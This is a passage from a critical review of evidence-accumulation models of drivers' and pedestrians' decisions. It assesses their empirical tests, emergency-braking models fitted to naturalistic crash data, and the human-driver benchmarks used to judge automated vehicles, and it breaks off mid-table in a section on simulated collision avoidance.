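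On average, the teams answered 71% of the questions correctly. A team that always answered "no difference" would have scored 52%, because that was the right answer to 29 of the 56 questions. The best team scored 84%, using a variant of the EZ shortcut. Two teams fitted no model and instead judged from summaries such as median response times and accuracy, using rules of thumb learned from years of working with accumulation models.

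Dutilh and colleagues also rescored the answers under two other assumptions about what the instruction to be accurate does. The table gives the average score for each kind of analysis.

| | Care changes only the boundary | Care also improves the evidence | Care also lengthens non-decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple diffusion model | 74% | 78% | 83% |
| Diffusion model with variation between trials | 73% | 77% | 78% |
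| Linear ballistic accumulator | 66% | 76% | 56% |
| No fitted model | 74% | 84% | 66% |

The middle column leaves out three data sets that the researchers could not rescore. On the original scoring, the teams' average was 71% with those three and 75% without them, so about four points of each gain in that column probably come from the omission. That accounts for all of the diffusion models' improvement but only part of the ballistic accumulator's.

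When only caution had changed, teams using diffusion models tended to wrongly report a longer non-decision time as well, while teams using ballistic accumulators tended to wrongly report easier processing. The teams had the same data, so at least some of these errors came from the models and not from the students. Without the questions about non-decision time, most of the teams using diffusion models scored above 80%, and one reached 93%, although the researchers did that analysis only after seeing the results. Most teams also missed the intended bias in three data sets, but they could hardly have detected it, because students who aimed for accuracy had shown no measurable bias.

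This affects how to read the ship and aircraft studies, which used the ballistic accumulator. In simulated air traffic control, participants under time pressure appeared to direct their attention less well. The ballistic accumulator often gives the same result when people are simply hurrying, so the finding may come from the model rather than a real change in attention. In the ship experiment, students who had something extra to remember became more cautious, but their evidence got worse. The model's known error would make evidence look better when people are more cautious, so this finding seems more reliable.

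I think the blinded results moderately support the view that the parameters measure real mental processes. Teams mostly recognised real changes in difficulty and caution, and most of their disagreements had an identifiable cause. But experts using summaries did as well as experts fitting models, which suggests that for simple experiments much of the benefit comes from knowing the theory. The conditions were also much better suited to fitting these models than traffic is. Each student made thousands of decisions about constant evidence with a clear beginning, while each left-turn driver made 120 decisions about a moving car.

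### Could these models fit anything?

A good fit means little if the model could fit any data. Jones and Dzhafarov (2014) proved in *Unfalsifiability and Mutual Translatability of Major Modeling Schemes for Choice Reaction Time* that the diffusion model and the ballistic accumulator can both fit any data if nothing restricts how the accumulation rate varies from one decision to the next.

In a simplified model, evidence rises from zero at a steady rate r, without noise, until it reaches a boundary b, so the decision takes b/r seconds. If the rate can differ from one decision to the next, the model can reproduce any decision times. With a boundary of 1, for example, rates of 1.25, 1, 2/3 and 1/3 give times of exactly 0.8, 1, 1.5 and 3 seconds. The model can also reproduce any choices if the answer the person did not choose always has a rate too low to reach the boundary first. No behaviour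 could therefore contradict this model. Models used in practice can fail only because modellers assume that the rates follow a particular distribution, usually the normal one. Jones and Dzhafarov point out that modellers have traditionally treated such assumptions as technical details, although the models' predictions come from them.

They also translated both models into a framework where the evidence grows without any randomness and the boundary varies instead. In a simplified case, a decision of 1.5 seconds could come from a rate of 0.67 and a boundary of 1, or from a rate of 1 and a boundary of 1.5. A driver whose attention varies might therefore produce the same data as one whose caution varies.

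Heathcote, Wagenmakers and Brown replied in *The Falsifiability of Actual Decision-Making Models* (2014) that any model becomes unfalsifiable if its parameters can follow arbitrarily flexible distributions, and that this is why nobody had proposed such a model in over half a century of decision research. Philip Smith, Ratcliff and Gail McKoon objected in the same year that the proof relies on removing the noise within each decision or making it negligible. In the standard diffusion model, that noise causes most of the variation in response times, and the modeller cannot adjust it from one decision to the next. In 2002, Ratcliff had already constructed plausible but fake data sets that the diffusion model could not fit.

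These replies refute the charge that working models can fit anything, but they are less effective against the point about technical details. There is a reason to assume that noise within a decision is normally distributed, since a sum of many small independent samples tends towards a normal distribution. It is much harder to say why the average drift should follow a normal distribution across decisions.

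Jones and Dzhafarov also found that assumptions about selective influence do not restrict the models either, except for the assumption that telling people to hurry or take care leaves the accumulation rates unchanged. In the stripped-down case, if care raises the boundary from 1 to 1.3 and the rates stay the same, every decision time must grow by exactly 30%, from 0.8 seconds to 1.04 and from 3 seconds to 3.9. Data could easily contradict that. However, the most useful constraint on the unrestricted models is among the least secure, because the recognition-memory experiment and the blinded study had put this assumption in doubt, and Jones and Dzhafarov themselves call it theoretically questionable.

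### When does a decision begin?

Laboratory researchers know when a decision starts because they put the stimulus on the screen. On a road, a driver may have been watching an oncoming car for some time before doing anything a researcher can record, so the researcher has to infer the start from the driver's behaviour or events in the traffic.

If the researcher's clock always starts half a second late and the evidence is constant, the estimated non-decision time is half a second too short and the other parameters are unaffected. If the timing error varies, the other estimates can also be wrong. Driver A from the earlier example has a drift of 0.8 and boundaries at ±1. Suppose that both of A's possible responses are timed, and that the clock is sometimes early and sometimes late, typically by half a second. The variance of A's response times then rises from 0.42 to 0.67, and the EZ formulas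 give a drift of 0.71, boundaries at ±1.12 and a non-decision time that is 0.22 seconds too short. The timing error alone makes A appear to be a more cautious driver with poorer judgement.

When the car is moving, starting the model's clock too late also means fitting it to the wrong evidence. For the cautious driver in the left-turn example, the drift towards going is 0.2 when the car is five seconds away, but it was 0.57 half a second earlier. A model that starts at five seconds leaves out the most favourable evidence, so the fit has to compensate through another parameter, perhaps by moving the starting point towards "go". A reader would then wrongly conclude that the driver was predisposed to go.

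Some experimenters avoid the problem by design. The oncoming car appeared suddenly in the first left-turn experiment, and Floor Bontje and Arkady Zgonnikov (2024) blocked the driver's view of the intersection until the decision could begin. Researchers using recordings of ordinary traffic cannot do either.

### Brain recordings

If people accumulate evidence before they respond, that accumulation should be measurable in something other than their responses. The best-known candidate is the centroparietal positivity, a voltage measured over the top and back of the scalp. In many laboratory tasks it starts to build shortly after the stimulus appears, rises faster when the evidence is stronger and peaks when the person responds, much as an accumulating total would.

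Markkula, Uludağ and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulation of continuously time-varying sensory evidence constrains neural and behavioral responses*, looked for this signal while people watched for a collision threat. Participants saw the back of a car on a screen, sized as if it were 20 or 40 metres away. After a random wait, the image began to grow as if the car were braking gently, at 0.35 or 0.7 m/s², and participants pressed a key as soon as they noticed. The analysis covered 22 people with about 180 responses each, enough to fit a model to each person separately.

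The key presses fitted accumulation better than a fixed threshold. People noticed slow growth at a lower rate of expansion than fast growth, whereas a fixed threshold predicts the same rate every time. Experts in accident litigation use such a threshold to judge whether an attentive driver could have avoided a crash, and Markkula and colleagues warn that its predictions can be wrong by several seconds. They also fitted a threshold model with noise, which has as many free parameters as their basic accumulator. The accumulator fitted better for all but one participant, by an average of 43 points on the AIC. However, the comparison did not include a rule based on how much larger the car looks, which remains a rival explanation here, as in the braking experiment.

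The brain recordings fit the model less well. Average response times ranged from 1.1 to 2.4 seconds depending on how the image grew, so an accumulating total should have risen for that long, and more gradually when the image grew slowly. Instead, the voltage built up in under half a second in every condition. The build-up began at nearly the same interval before the key press whatever the growth rate, and the averages for any two conditions differed by at most 22 milliseconds. The researchers then searched for parameter values that would match both the key presses and the voltage build-up, and found none.

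Markkula and colleagues suggest that one part of the brain, perhaps an evolutionarily old region below the cortex, accumulates looming without producing a signal that the electrodes pick up. Once it detects a threat, a second, faster process turns the detection into a key press and produces the recorded signal. An accumulator model fitted the times at which the voltage began to rise better than a threshold model did, which supports this idea. But if the voltage begins to rise at a roughly fixed interval before the key press, these onset times are the response times shifted by a constant, with some measurement error, so fitting them adds little independent evidence. Markkula and colleagues say that they did not predict the late signal and that their analysis of its onset was exploratory. The recordings therefore support a decision with at least one late stage, but they do not confirm that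 the brain accumulates looming before it.

Bontje and colleagues describe two related experiments on pedestrians, in which brain recordings helped to choose between models of the evidence. Ma and colleagues (2025) compared a model whose drift depended on time-to-arrival with one whose drift depended on how worthwhile the pedestrian expected crossing to be. The recordings were more consistent with the second model. In 2026 they gave pedestrians an additional mental load and tested which part of the model it affected, such as the noise in the evidence or the strength of the pedestrian's response to it. In the best-fitting version, load weakened the response to the evidence, and the recordings were consistent with this.

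The 2026 result is the kind of support a process model needs, because the recordings were not used to choose the version that best fitted the crossing times. At least for pedestrians with one kind of load, it answers the previous section's question about whether distracted drivers' delay comes from poorer processing or greater caution. However, the result comes from a single publication.

### How sure was the driver?

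Confidence ratings are an easier independent measure to collect, and they can distinguish models that choices and response times cannot. In the left-turn experiment by Bontje and Zgonnikov, drivers also rated their confidence in their decision. One model kept a single total of evidence, as in the standard diffusion model, and the other was a race between separate totals, as in the ballistic accumulator. Both fitted the choices and response times about equally well.

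The models explain a driver's confidence differently. In a race model, the losing total may be far behind the winning one or almost level with it, so confidence can depend on the margin between them. In a model with a single total, that total is always exactly at the boundary when the driver decides, so on its own it would make the driver equally confident in every decision to go. Confidence can vary if evidence keeps accumulating after the driver has committed. Half a second at a drift of 0.8 adds 0.4 to the total on average, but half a second at 0.2 adds only 0.1, so confidence would be higher after a better gap.

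The ratings supported the model in which a single total keeps accumulating. Bontje and Zgonnikov had fitted the decision parameters without using the ratings, which makes the comparison more convincing. However, the model still needed extra assumptions to turn evidence into a rating. Continued accumulation would also let the model represent drivers changing their minds, which the earlier left-turn model could not do. Researchers could test such a model against the pedal movements of the drivers who set off and then stopped short.

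### Testing practice in traffic research

Researchers who model traffic have seldom used checks like these. The review by Bontje and colleagues covers 28 publications that apply accumulation models to drivers' and pedestrians' decisions. They draw on 26 data sets, eight of which appear in more than one publication. Ten of the 28 test an accumulation model on data that were not used to fit it. Four of these predict observations that the researchers had held back, three apply a model to an independent data set, and four forecast a condition left out of the fitting. One publication does two of these. Only three of the 28, the two pedestrian studies with brain recordings and the study of confidence, compare the model with an independent measure.

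Fourteen publications fit one set of parameters to the pooled data of all participants. This is understandable when each person makes few decisions, but the parameters may not describe any individual. Suppose drivers A and B from the earlier table contribute equally to a data set, and each has a non-decision time of 0.3 seconds. They make the same choices, but B is slower. The last row gives the EZ estimates from their pooled data.

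| | Boundary | Drift | Non-decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 s |
| Driver B | 1.5 | 0.53 | 0.30 s |
| One fit to both | 1.38 | 0.58 | 0.06 s |

Nobody can see a car and move a foot in 0.06 seconds. The difference between the two drivers inflated the variance, and the formulas can only account for it by distorting the parameters. A pooled fit also hides the slowest or least cautious drivers, and safety questions are often about those drivers.

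Hierarchical models estimate parameters for each person but assume that these come from a common distribution, so the estimates for people with few decisions also draw on data from the other participants. Only one publication in the review, a study of pedestrians by Theisen and colleagues (2024) with 130 participants, checked its pooled results this way. The hierarchical analysis gave the same patterns, which supports the pooled results of that experiment, though the experiment had far more participants than most.

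Twenty-three of the 28 publications share at least one author with the review. Bontje and colleagues disclose this and judged all the publications by the same criteria, and this much overlap is hard to avoid in a small field. But it means that largely the same people build the models, decide how to test them and summarise the results. A blinded exercise like the one with moving dots would help. One group could record drivers in three separate conditions (in fog, under a deadline and with a distracting task), remove the labels, and ask other groups to identify each condition from the fitted parameters. The review lists no test of this kind.

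## Crash records, near-crashes and the human benchmarks built on them

Drivers in a simulator know they cannot get hurt, and after one sudden hazard they expect another. Real emergencies avoid both problems, but they are so rare that researchers must record a great deal of ordinary driving to capture a few. In SHRP2, the largest public study of this kind, researchers put cameras and sensors in the cars of more than 3,000 US volunteers and recorded over 80 million kilometres of driving. Three groups have used these recordings to study when drivers brake, but only one fitted an accumulation model to them.

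### When drivers brake in real emergencies

Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016), in *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, analysed 116 rear-end crashes and 241 rear-end near-crashes. They combined SHRP2 events with camera recordings from commercial fleets, which included trucks and buses. A near-crash was an event that forced a rapid evasive manoeuvre, typically braking harder than 0.5 g. They inferred the start of braking from the vehicle's acceleration.

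They measured urgency by relative looming, where a value of 0.2 per second means that the vehicles will collide in about five seconds if neither changes speed. The table shows when drivers began to brake, counted from the moment they first saw relative looming of at least 0.2 per second.

| | Events | Braked before 0.2 | Braked within a second after | Braked later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver was watching as looming reached 0.2 | 122 | 20 | 80 | 22 |
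| Driver looked up when looming was already above 0.2 | 142 | 0 | 141 | 1 |

Drivers who looked up late braked after 0.42 seconds on average, and car drivers braked sooner in more urgent situations. A much-cited review by Marc Green (2000) gave typical reaction times of 1.5 seconds for a surprise and 1.25 seconds for common signals such as brake lights. But in 59% of the events, the brake lights of the vehicle ahead were already on throughout the driver's last look at the road, and in 7% they never came on. In most of the rest, the driver braked more than a second after the lights came on, sometimes five or six seconds. A reaction time measured from the brake lights therefore mostly reflects how long the situation took to become urgent.

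The sample includes only events that ended in a crash or near-crash. It leaves out drivers who avoided both by braking early and gently, which could explain why so few drivers in it braked before looming reached 0.2. Markkula and colleagues accept that this biases their sample, but doubt that it produced the main pattern. If the recorded drivers were just the slow end of an ordinary range of reaction times, their braking should not have been so concentrated in the second after looming reached 0.2. The low number of drivers who neither braked nor steered, 10 of the 323 analysed, also supports their view. If drivers had a fixed, slow reaction time, many of those in urgent situations would have hit the vehicle ahead before braking, and these crashes would be in the sample.

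Urgency was also not assigned at random in the recordings. People who follow closely get into more urgent situations, and following closely may also make them more alert. To check for this, the researchers used the timing pattern from the recordings to predict average braking times in four simulator experiments, where the experimenters set the speeds and distances. The predictions accounted for 73% of the variation between the four averages. This is good evidence that urgency itself affects braking time, but four averages are too few to establish the exact form of the relationship.

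Markkula and colleagues suggest accumulation as the explanation but did not fit an accumulation model, and they acknowledge that a simple threshold on looming describes the typical timing well. They prefer accumulation because it would also explain why braking times varied so much among drivers who were watching the road, and why greater urgency sped up drivers who looked up late. They also noticed, in what they call anecdotal observations, that some of the latest responses came when the other driver did something very unexpected, such as signalling to leave a motorway and then stopping in the lane. An accumulator can treat the turn signal as evidence against the need to brake, whereas a looming threshold would have to be modified to depend on the driver's expectations.

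### An accumulation model fitted to crashes

Svärd, Markkula and Engström (2017), in *A quantitative driver model of pre-crash brake onset and control*, showed by simulation that an accumulation model could reproduce these patterns. Svärd, Markkula and colleagues (2021), in *Computational modeling of driver pre-crash brake response, with and without off-road glances*, then fitted the model to SHRP2 recordings, which nobody had done before for a model of human braking. For the start of braking, the model uses the same accumulator as Xue and colleagues did for their simulator data, with two changes:

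dA/dt = K · e(t) − M − C · A + noise

The evidence is now e(t), the difference between the relative looming the driver sees and the relative looming the driver expects. The term C · A makes old evidence fade. The sensitivity K, the constant M and the boundary of 1 work as before. After pressing the brake, the simulated driver expects the looming to shrink. If it does not shrink as expected, evidence builds up again and the driver brakes harder.

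The researchers used 13 crashes and 39 near-crashes. They removed the driver's braking from each recording and let the car continue at constant speed, so that the model could brake in the driver's place. They ran the model 1,000 times on each event and checked how often its braking matched the real driver's in timing and build-up of force. They then searched for the parameters that made the real responses most likely.

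The clearest result is that the new model fits better when drivers can accumulate looming at a reduced rate while looking away from the road. Earlier models assumed that they take in nothing during this time. With all 52 events, the best-fitting rate was 31% of normal, and the AIC corrected for small samples fell from 569 to 509. On this estimate, a driver who glances at a phone for two seconds gains roughly as much evidence as from watching the road for 0.6 seconds. In a separate experiment, Svärd, Bärgman and Victor also found signs that drivers use peripheral vision to gather evidence for braking while they look away. A regression could include the length of the last glance, but the accumulation model can be applied to any sequence of glances.

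Another result is less secure. Fitted to the 13 crashes alone, the best model gave drivers who had kept their eyes on the road a sensitivity of 3.0, and those who had looked away 18.6. Svärd and colleagues suggest that drowsiness or wrong expectations may dull drivers' responses and so cause crashes even when drivers are watching the road. But drivers who watch the road and respond promptly usually avoid crashing, so the watching drivers left in a sample of crashes will be those who responded slowly, if only by chance. When the researchers added the near-crashes, the estimates became almost equal, at 6.0 and 5.5. They suggest that drivers in near-crashes were more attentive, but selecting drivers by outcome would produce the same change.

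The small sample also made it hard to determine the parameters. The researchers twice fitted a version with eight free parameters to the 13 crashes, and the two fits were almost equally good but gave sensitivities of 2.7 and 7.9. They then fixed most of the parameters and estimated only three to five. Because the 52 events came from 49 drivers, the researchers could not estimate parameters for each driver, and the fits have the drawbacks of pooled data described in the previous section.

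In the simpler models, 74% of simulated brake onsets came within 0.6 seconds (half a standard deviation of the real onset times) of the real one. If the real times were normally distributed, always guessing their average would have been as close only 38% of the time. For how sharply the braking built up, the corresponding figure was 37%, no better than guessing the average. Svärd and colleagues had deliberately prioritised timing.

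The researchers tested the model on the same events they had used to fit it. They tentatively conclude that a model fitted to near-crashes can also reproduce crashes, which would be useful because crashes are scarce. But they included the 13 crashes in every set of events they used for fitting, so they have not tested this. They also did not fit a threshold model or a regression to the same events. An accumulation model can reproduce the timing of emergency braking reasonably well, but we don't know whether a simpler model would have done as well.

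### Responding to surprise

Looming works as evidence only when one vehicle closes in on another from behind. In other conflicts it is often unclear what the driver is responding to, or when to start measuring the response time. In *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (2022), Engström, Liu and colleagues at Waymo propose starting at the first evidence that contradicts the driver's expectations. For example, brake lights ahead do not count if both cars are approaching a red light, because the driver behind expects them.

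They applied this to 36 rear-end conflicts from SHRP2, nearly all of them near-crashes, in which the driver was looking ahead and seemed unimpaired. Annotators marked the first surprising evidence in the video and the point at which it became conclusive, defined as the car ahead growing in the driver's view by 0.05 radians per second. The time between the two is the ramp-up time, R. A regression then gave the response time in seconds, counted from the first surprising evidence:

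RT = 0.63 + 0.47 · R

The correlation between ramp-up time and response time was 0.55, so ramp-up time accounts for about 30% of the variation.

Engström and colleagues motivate this regression by accumulation, and a short derivation shows the connection. Suppose that surprise rises steadily to a level S over the ramp-up time and then stays there. The ramp contributes half as much evidence as full surprise would have, so by any later time t the driver has accumulated S · (t − R/2). This total reaches a boundary a when

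t = a/S + R/2

The result is a straight line with a slope of 0.5, close to the 0.47 in the data. If the ramp-up time is longer than 2a/S, the driver reaches the boundary during the ramp, and the response time is √(2aR/S).

However, a driver who accumulates nothing and responds 0.63 seconds after surprise passes half its full level would also respond at 0.63 + R/2. The table applies these rules to the four simulator experiments above, for which Engström and colleagues calculated the ramp-up times. The last two columns use the regression's 0.63 seconds for a/S and for the fixed delay.

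| Ramp-up time | Drivers | Actual average | Regression | Accumulator | Threshold with delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 s | 10 | 1.04 s | 0.94 s | 0.98 s | 0.98 s |
| 2.6 s | 20 | 2.18 s | 1.87 s | 1.81 s | 1.93 s |
| 2.9 s | 48 | 1.82 s | 2.02 s | 1.91 s | 2.08 s |
| 3.6 s | 8 | 3.16 s | 2.36 s | 2.13 s | 2.43 s |

All three rules do much better than a fixed 1.25 seconds, which is 1.9 seconds too short in the last row. The regression does fairly well, given that three of the four ramp-up times are longer than 2.2 seconds, the longest in its data. But the averages are not enough to distinguish the accumulator from the threshold.

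Judging the onset after the fact can also make ramp-up time and response time correlate even if drivers ignore the ramp-up entirely. If annotators place the first surprising evidence 0.3 seconds too early, both times become 0.3 seconds too long. The dependence is probably real, though, because in the simulator the brake lights came on at a known moment, and a line through the four averages still shows response time rising by about 0.64 seconds for each second of ramp-up. Engström and colleagues also chose the 0.05 threshold partly because it improved the regression's fit, which makes the fit look somewhat better than it would on new events.

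They also describe a true accumulation model, in which the driver accumulates surprise and responds when the total reaches a boundary. A machine-learned model, trained on large amounts of driving data, predicts where another vehicle will be one second later. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to the vehicle's actual position. If a typical prediction error is 0.2 metres, for example, a car 0.2 metres from its expected position adds 0.5 to the surprise and a car 0.6 metres away adds 4.5. The researchers tuned the accumulation model to response times obtained with their annotation method and demonstrated it on one simulated cut-in, in which a car moves into the lane just ahead of another. They present this as an illustration, not a test. Bontje and colleagues accordingly class this study as an evaluation of a simplified form of accumulation, and the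 study by Markkula and colleagues as a comparison without fitting.

### The regulation's careful driver

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without a human driving. It requires them to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", and an annex gives two driver models as guidance on which collisions such a driver could have prevented. The models cover another car cutting in, the car ahead braking suddenly, and the car ahead changing lane to reveal a slower one.

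In the first model, the driver notices a cut-in when the other car has strayed more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The driver brakes hard, but only if a collision is less than two seconds away. The second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, uses the other car's movement to predict whether the paths will cross. It brakes gently for a developing risk and harder when a crash is imminent.

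The first model is a process model, but its fixed delay of 1.15 seconds conflicts with the finding that drivers respond faster in more urgent situations. If the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the other car is 1.8 metres wide, the car touches the lane marking after moving 0.85 metres sideways. If it drifts over at 0.5 metres per second, it is 0.1 metres across the marking when the model can first brake. If it swerves over at 1.5 metres per second, a situation in which a real driver would respond faster, it is already 1.25 metres across.

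In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) tested both models on 38 near-crashes from SHRP2 in which another car cut in. They removed the real driver's braking, kept the car at constant speed, and let each model take over. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

| Response compared with the real driver | Fixed-delay model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
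|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, without a crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake | 4 | 0 |

The fixed-delay model typically braked half a second later than the human. Its three crashes all happened when the other car moved sideways quickly, which is consistent with the calculation above. The Fuzzy Safety Model typically braked 0.7 seconds earlier than the human, and once it braked for a car two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the fixed-delay model is neither competent nor careful, and that the fuzzy model may be too careful.

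The sample supports the first conclusion better than the second. The researchers studied only near-crashes, so the human drivers had a perfect record and a model could at best equal them. This probably matters little, because only 3 of the 685 events from which the sample came were crashes. It matters more that the sample leaves out drivers who saw the cut-in coming and eased off, and so never had a near-crash. The drivers in the sample therefore probably responded later than careful drivers generally do. A model that responds even later can hardly represent a careful driver, but a model that responds earlier may well represent one. The better evidence against the fuzzy model comes from everyday motorway driving, where a 2022 study by Konstantinos Mattas and colleagues found that the model often braked for cars that never left their own lane.

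### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo told Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, that it uses the surprise framework to analyse response timing when a crash is imminent. The published timing for NIEON, Waymo's model of an unimpaired driver with eyes on the conflict, comes from the regression on 36 events. Waymo's benchmark is therefore based on a cognitive theory, but the calculation fitted to human data is a statistical model. The regulation's fixed-delay model has explicit mental steps but describes drivers less accurately. For a benchmark, letting the response depend on urgency seems to matter more than whether the model is statistical or cognitive.

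NIEON has not been tested in the same way as the UN models. Olleja and colleagues recommend considering it for future benchmarks, but did not run it on their 38 cut-ins. Engström and colleagues fitted it only to rear-end conflicts and leave its validation on other conflict types to later work, estimating that about thirty types would cover most real events. A child stepping out between stopped vehicles, as in the Santa Monica collision, gives a driver almost no ramp-up time, so the predicted response time would be close to the regression's constant of 0.63 seconds.

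Small errors in that figure matter. Suppose that the hypothetical driver in Santa Monica was also travelling at 17 mph and braked at a constant 7 m/s². To hit the child at 14 mph, this driver must have started braking about 1.3 metres before the point of impact. Braking a tenth of a second earlier would have reduced the impact speed to 12 mph, and braking a tenth of a second later would have raised it to nearly 16 mph. Attentive drivers' response times differ by far more than that, so a range of impact speeds would be more informative than a single one. Engström and colleagues note that their model gives one reference time for each situation, whereas a model of the full distribution, including the rare slow responses, could estimate the risk of a crash.

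A response benchmark also treats the conditions at the start of the conflict as fixed. A careful driver passing a school might have been going slower than 17 mph, a choice that NIEON's timing model cannot represent. Engström and colleagues describe modelling such precautions as future research, and the beliefs simulated in Waymo's newer Reference Driver are a step towards such models.

### What crash rates answer instead

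A crash-rate benchmark doesn't need a hypothetical driver. It compares how often automated vehicles and humans crash over the same amount of driving, so it reflects how well they stay out of conflicts as well as how well they respond to them. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) contrasts two official measures. The international standard ISO 21448 uses accidents per kilometre, while a 2022 EU regulation uses accidents per hour to remove the influence of speed. The choice of measure can change the result. If cars crash once every 10,000 hours both in a city at 20 km/h and on a motorway at 100 km/h, the rates per hour are equal, but the rate per kilometre is five times higher in the city.

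Showing that a crash rate is low also takes a lot of driving. If a system crashes r times per kilometre on average, the chance that it covers D kilometres without a crash is e^(−rD), which falls to 5% when D is about 3/r. A system would therefore have to drive about three million kilometres without a serious crash to show, with 95% confidence, that it beats a human rate of one per million kilometres. For a type of crash that happens once every 100 million kilometres, it would need about 300 million. After each major software update, the earlier kilometres may no longer count.

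Comparisons of rates are also observational, because automated vehicles drive in particular places and conditions. Human figures for the whole country would include driving on rural roads and in snow, which an urban robotaxi never does. Researchers can make the comparison closer by choosing similar human drivers. For example, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites a 2023 benchmark from the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute based on crashes of human ride-hail drivers.

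Even a perfectly measured crash rate could not show whether a human driver would have avoided the Santa Monica collision. A system that crashes half as often as humans may still hit a child whom an attentive driver would have avoided, and it may also prevent many collisions that no human could have. Judging a single collision requires a model of how a human driver would respond, and the models now in use have had few tests against real emergencies.

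## Simulated road users with mechanisms added and removed

The models behind the human benchmarks describe one driver reacting to one hazard. At a pedestrian crossing, the driver and pedestrian influence each other. The pedestrian can step out more easily if the driver slows early, and stepping out makes the driver slow. Researchers who simulate such encounters often list behaviours that people are known to show, build a simulated road user from a few basic assumptions, and add mechanisms until the simulation reproduces every behaviour on the list. They then remove one mechanism at a time to see which behaviours disappear.

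### Five behaviours at a crossing

The most ambitious use of this method comes from Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration*. They simulated a driver and a pedestrian whose straight paths cross, and chose five behaviours that earlier studies had documented:

- Drivers who intend to go first sometimes speed up.
- Drivers who give way often brake harder than they need to and stop well short of the crossing.
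- Pedestrians slow down before crossing in front of a car that is giving way.
- Pedestrians also slow down before crossing in front of a car that is not giving way.
- Pedestrians start to cross before a car that is giving way has stopped.

In the simplest version, the simulated person considers a few changes of speed, predicts where both people will be half a second later, and picks the change with the best result. Results score higher for progress and lower for discomfort, a collision course and, for drivers, breaking a priority rule. In this version, the simulated pedestrian hesitated in front of a car that was giving way and started to cross before the car had stopped, but the simulation showed none of the other three behaviours.

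The researchers then let each simulated person reason about what the other wanted and how the other would respond. This did not make drivers stop short, because they looked only half a second ahead and stopping short has no benefit in that time. A driver 40 metres from the crossing at 10 metres per second can stop in time by braking at 1.25 m/s². Braking at 1.6 m/s² stops the car almost nine metres early. Over the next half second, the harder braking only adds discomfort, but over the whole encounter it may persuade the pedestrian to go sooner, so that the driver can move off sooner. When the simulated driver both reasoned about the pedestrian and valued the whole rest of the encounter, it stopped short. It also sped up to go first, though much less than human drivers do.

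The simulated pedestrians needed another mechanism to hesitate in front of a car that kept its speed. Markkula and colleagues tried adding noise to the pedestrians' vision and to the values they assigned to actions, and only noise in vision made them slow down. An invented example shows why. Suppose a pedestrian needs three seconds to cross and the car is four seconds away. Crossing ahead of the car is worth 0.6, waiting 0.3, and being caught in the road −1. A pedestrian who sees perfectly walks on. If the pedestrian's estimate of the car's arrival time is equally likely to be 2.5, 4 or 5.5 seconds, it is right on average, but the value of crossing averages only 0.07, so waiting looks better. Random errors added directly to the values would leave the average value of crossing at 0.6.

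The evidence for the last two mechanisms came from an experiment in which 60 people in a virtual-reality room decided whether to cross between two cars that were two to five seconds apart. In the 40% of the 7,200 trials where the second car braked to let them cross, crossing times had two peaks, one early and one when the car had almost stopped. The model reproduced both peaks only when it combined successive glimpses into a best estimate (Bayesian perception) and accumulated evidence before acting.

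| Mechanism | Behaviour that failed without it |
|---|---|
| Valuing the whole encounter, and reasoning about the other person | Drivers stopping short or speeding up to go first |
| Noisy vision | Pedestrians hesitating in front of a car that keeps its speed |
| Bayesian perception and accumulation | Two peaks in crossing times |

Markkula and colleagues state that only a model with all of these mechanisms accounts for all five behaviours. The evidence for accumulation is narrower, because versions without it passed the tests based on the five behaviours and only the crossing times ruled them out. The researchers therefore used the 7,200 trials to help choose the final model, but not to fit its parameters.

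A second, cleaner test used 32 pairs of people. One person drove a car simulator while the other stood as a pedestrian in the virtual-reality room, and both saw the same street. They imagined that they were late for a meeting. The pedestrian stepped up to the kerb when the car was three to seven seconds away, with or without a zebra crossing. Over 1,280 encounters, who went first depended on how many seconds away the car was and on whether there was a zebra crossing. Simulated pairs predicted both effects well without any fitting.

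### An accumulator that can get stuck

Before making either comparison, the researchers dropped parameter settings in which some simulated pedestrians stayed at the kerb even after the car had stopped for them, or some pairs had not finished crossing after 20 seconds. Markkula and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to their accumulation formula, which works differently from the accumulators in earlier sections.

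In their formula, each new estimate of an action's value replaces a little of the old total. The total therefore approaches the current value and climbs no higher. Suppose that going is better than staying put by a constant amount u, and that the person acts when the total passes a threshold Δ. Without noise, the time to act is

t = T · ln( u / (u − Δ) )

where T sets how quickly new estimates replace old ones. With T at 0.5 seconds and Δ at 0.3, an advantage of 0.8 leads to action after 0.24 seconds and an advantage of 0.4 after 0.69. An advantage of 0.25 never does. In a standard accumulator, any steady advantage is enough if the person waits long enough.

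This mechanism is closer to a threshold on a smoothed signal, the kind of alternative to evidence accumulation that the braking experiments could not rule out. The two-peaked crossing times therefore support the idea that pedestrians take time to respond to changing evidence, but only weakly support the idea that they accumulate it.

### A driver who avoids collisions

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) relied more heavily on removing mechanisms. Four of the seven authors work at Waymo. Their simulated driver predicts many possible paths for another vehicle, giving more weight to those that obey traffic rules, and keeps to a plan while it is going well. Signs that the plan is going badly add up, and when the total reaches a threshold, the driver samples new plans and picks the best. Active inference is a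 theory in which people act to make their observations match what they expect and prefer.

The researchers tested the model in three emergencies. In one, the car ahead braked hard. In another, an oncoming car drifted into the driver's lane at a steep, medium or shallow angle. In the third, a car turned into the driver's lane from a side road without giving way. The researchers tuned the parameters by hand on the first two emergencies and kept them unchanged for the third.

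The result on the third is the strongest evidence for the model. In a Canadian simulator study, people mostly avoided the turning car when it had started from a standstill but often hit it when it turned without stopping. The model did the same, and its median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of theirs.

The researchers then removed one mechanism at a time:

| Mechanism removed | Effect on the simulated driver |
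|---|---|
| Accumulation | Reacted far too early; avoided every crash with the turning car that had not stopped |
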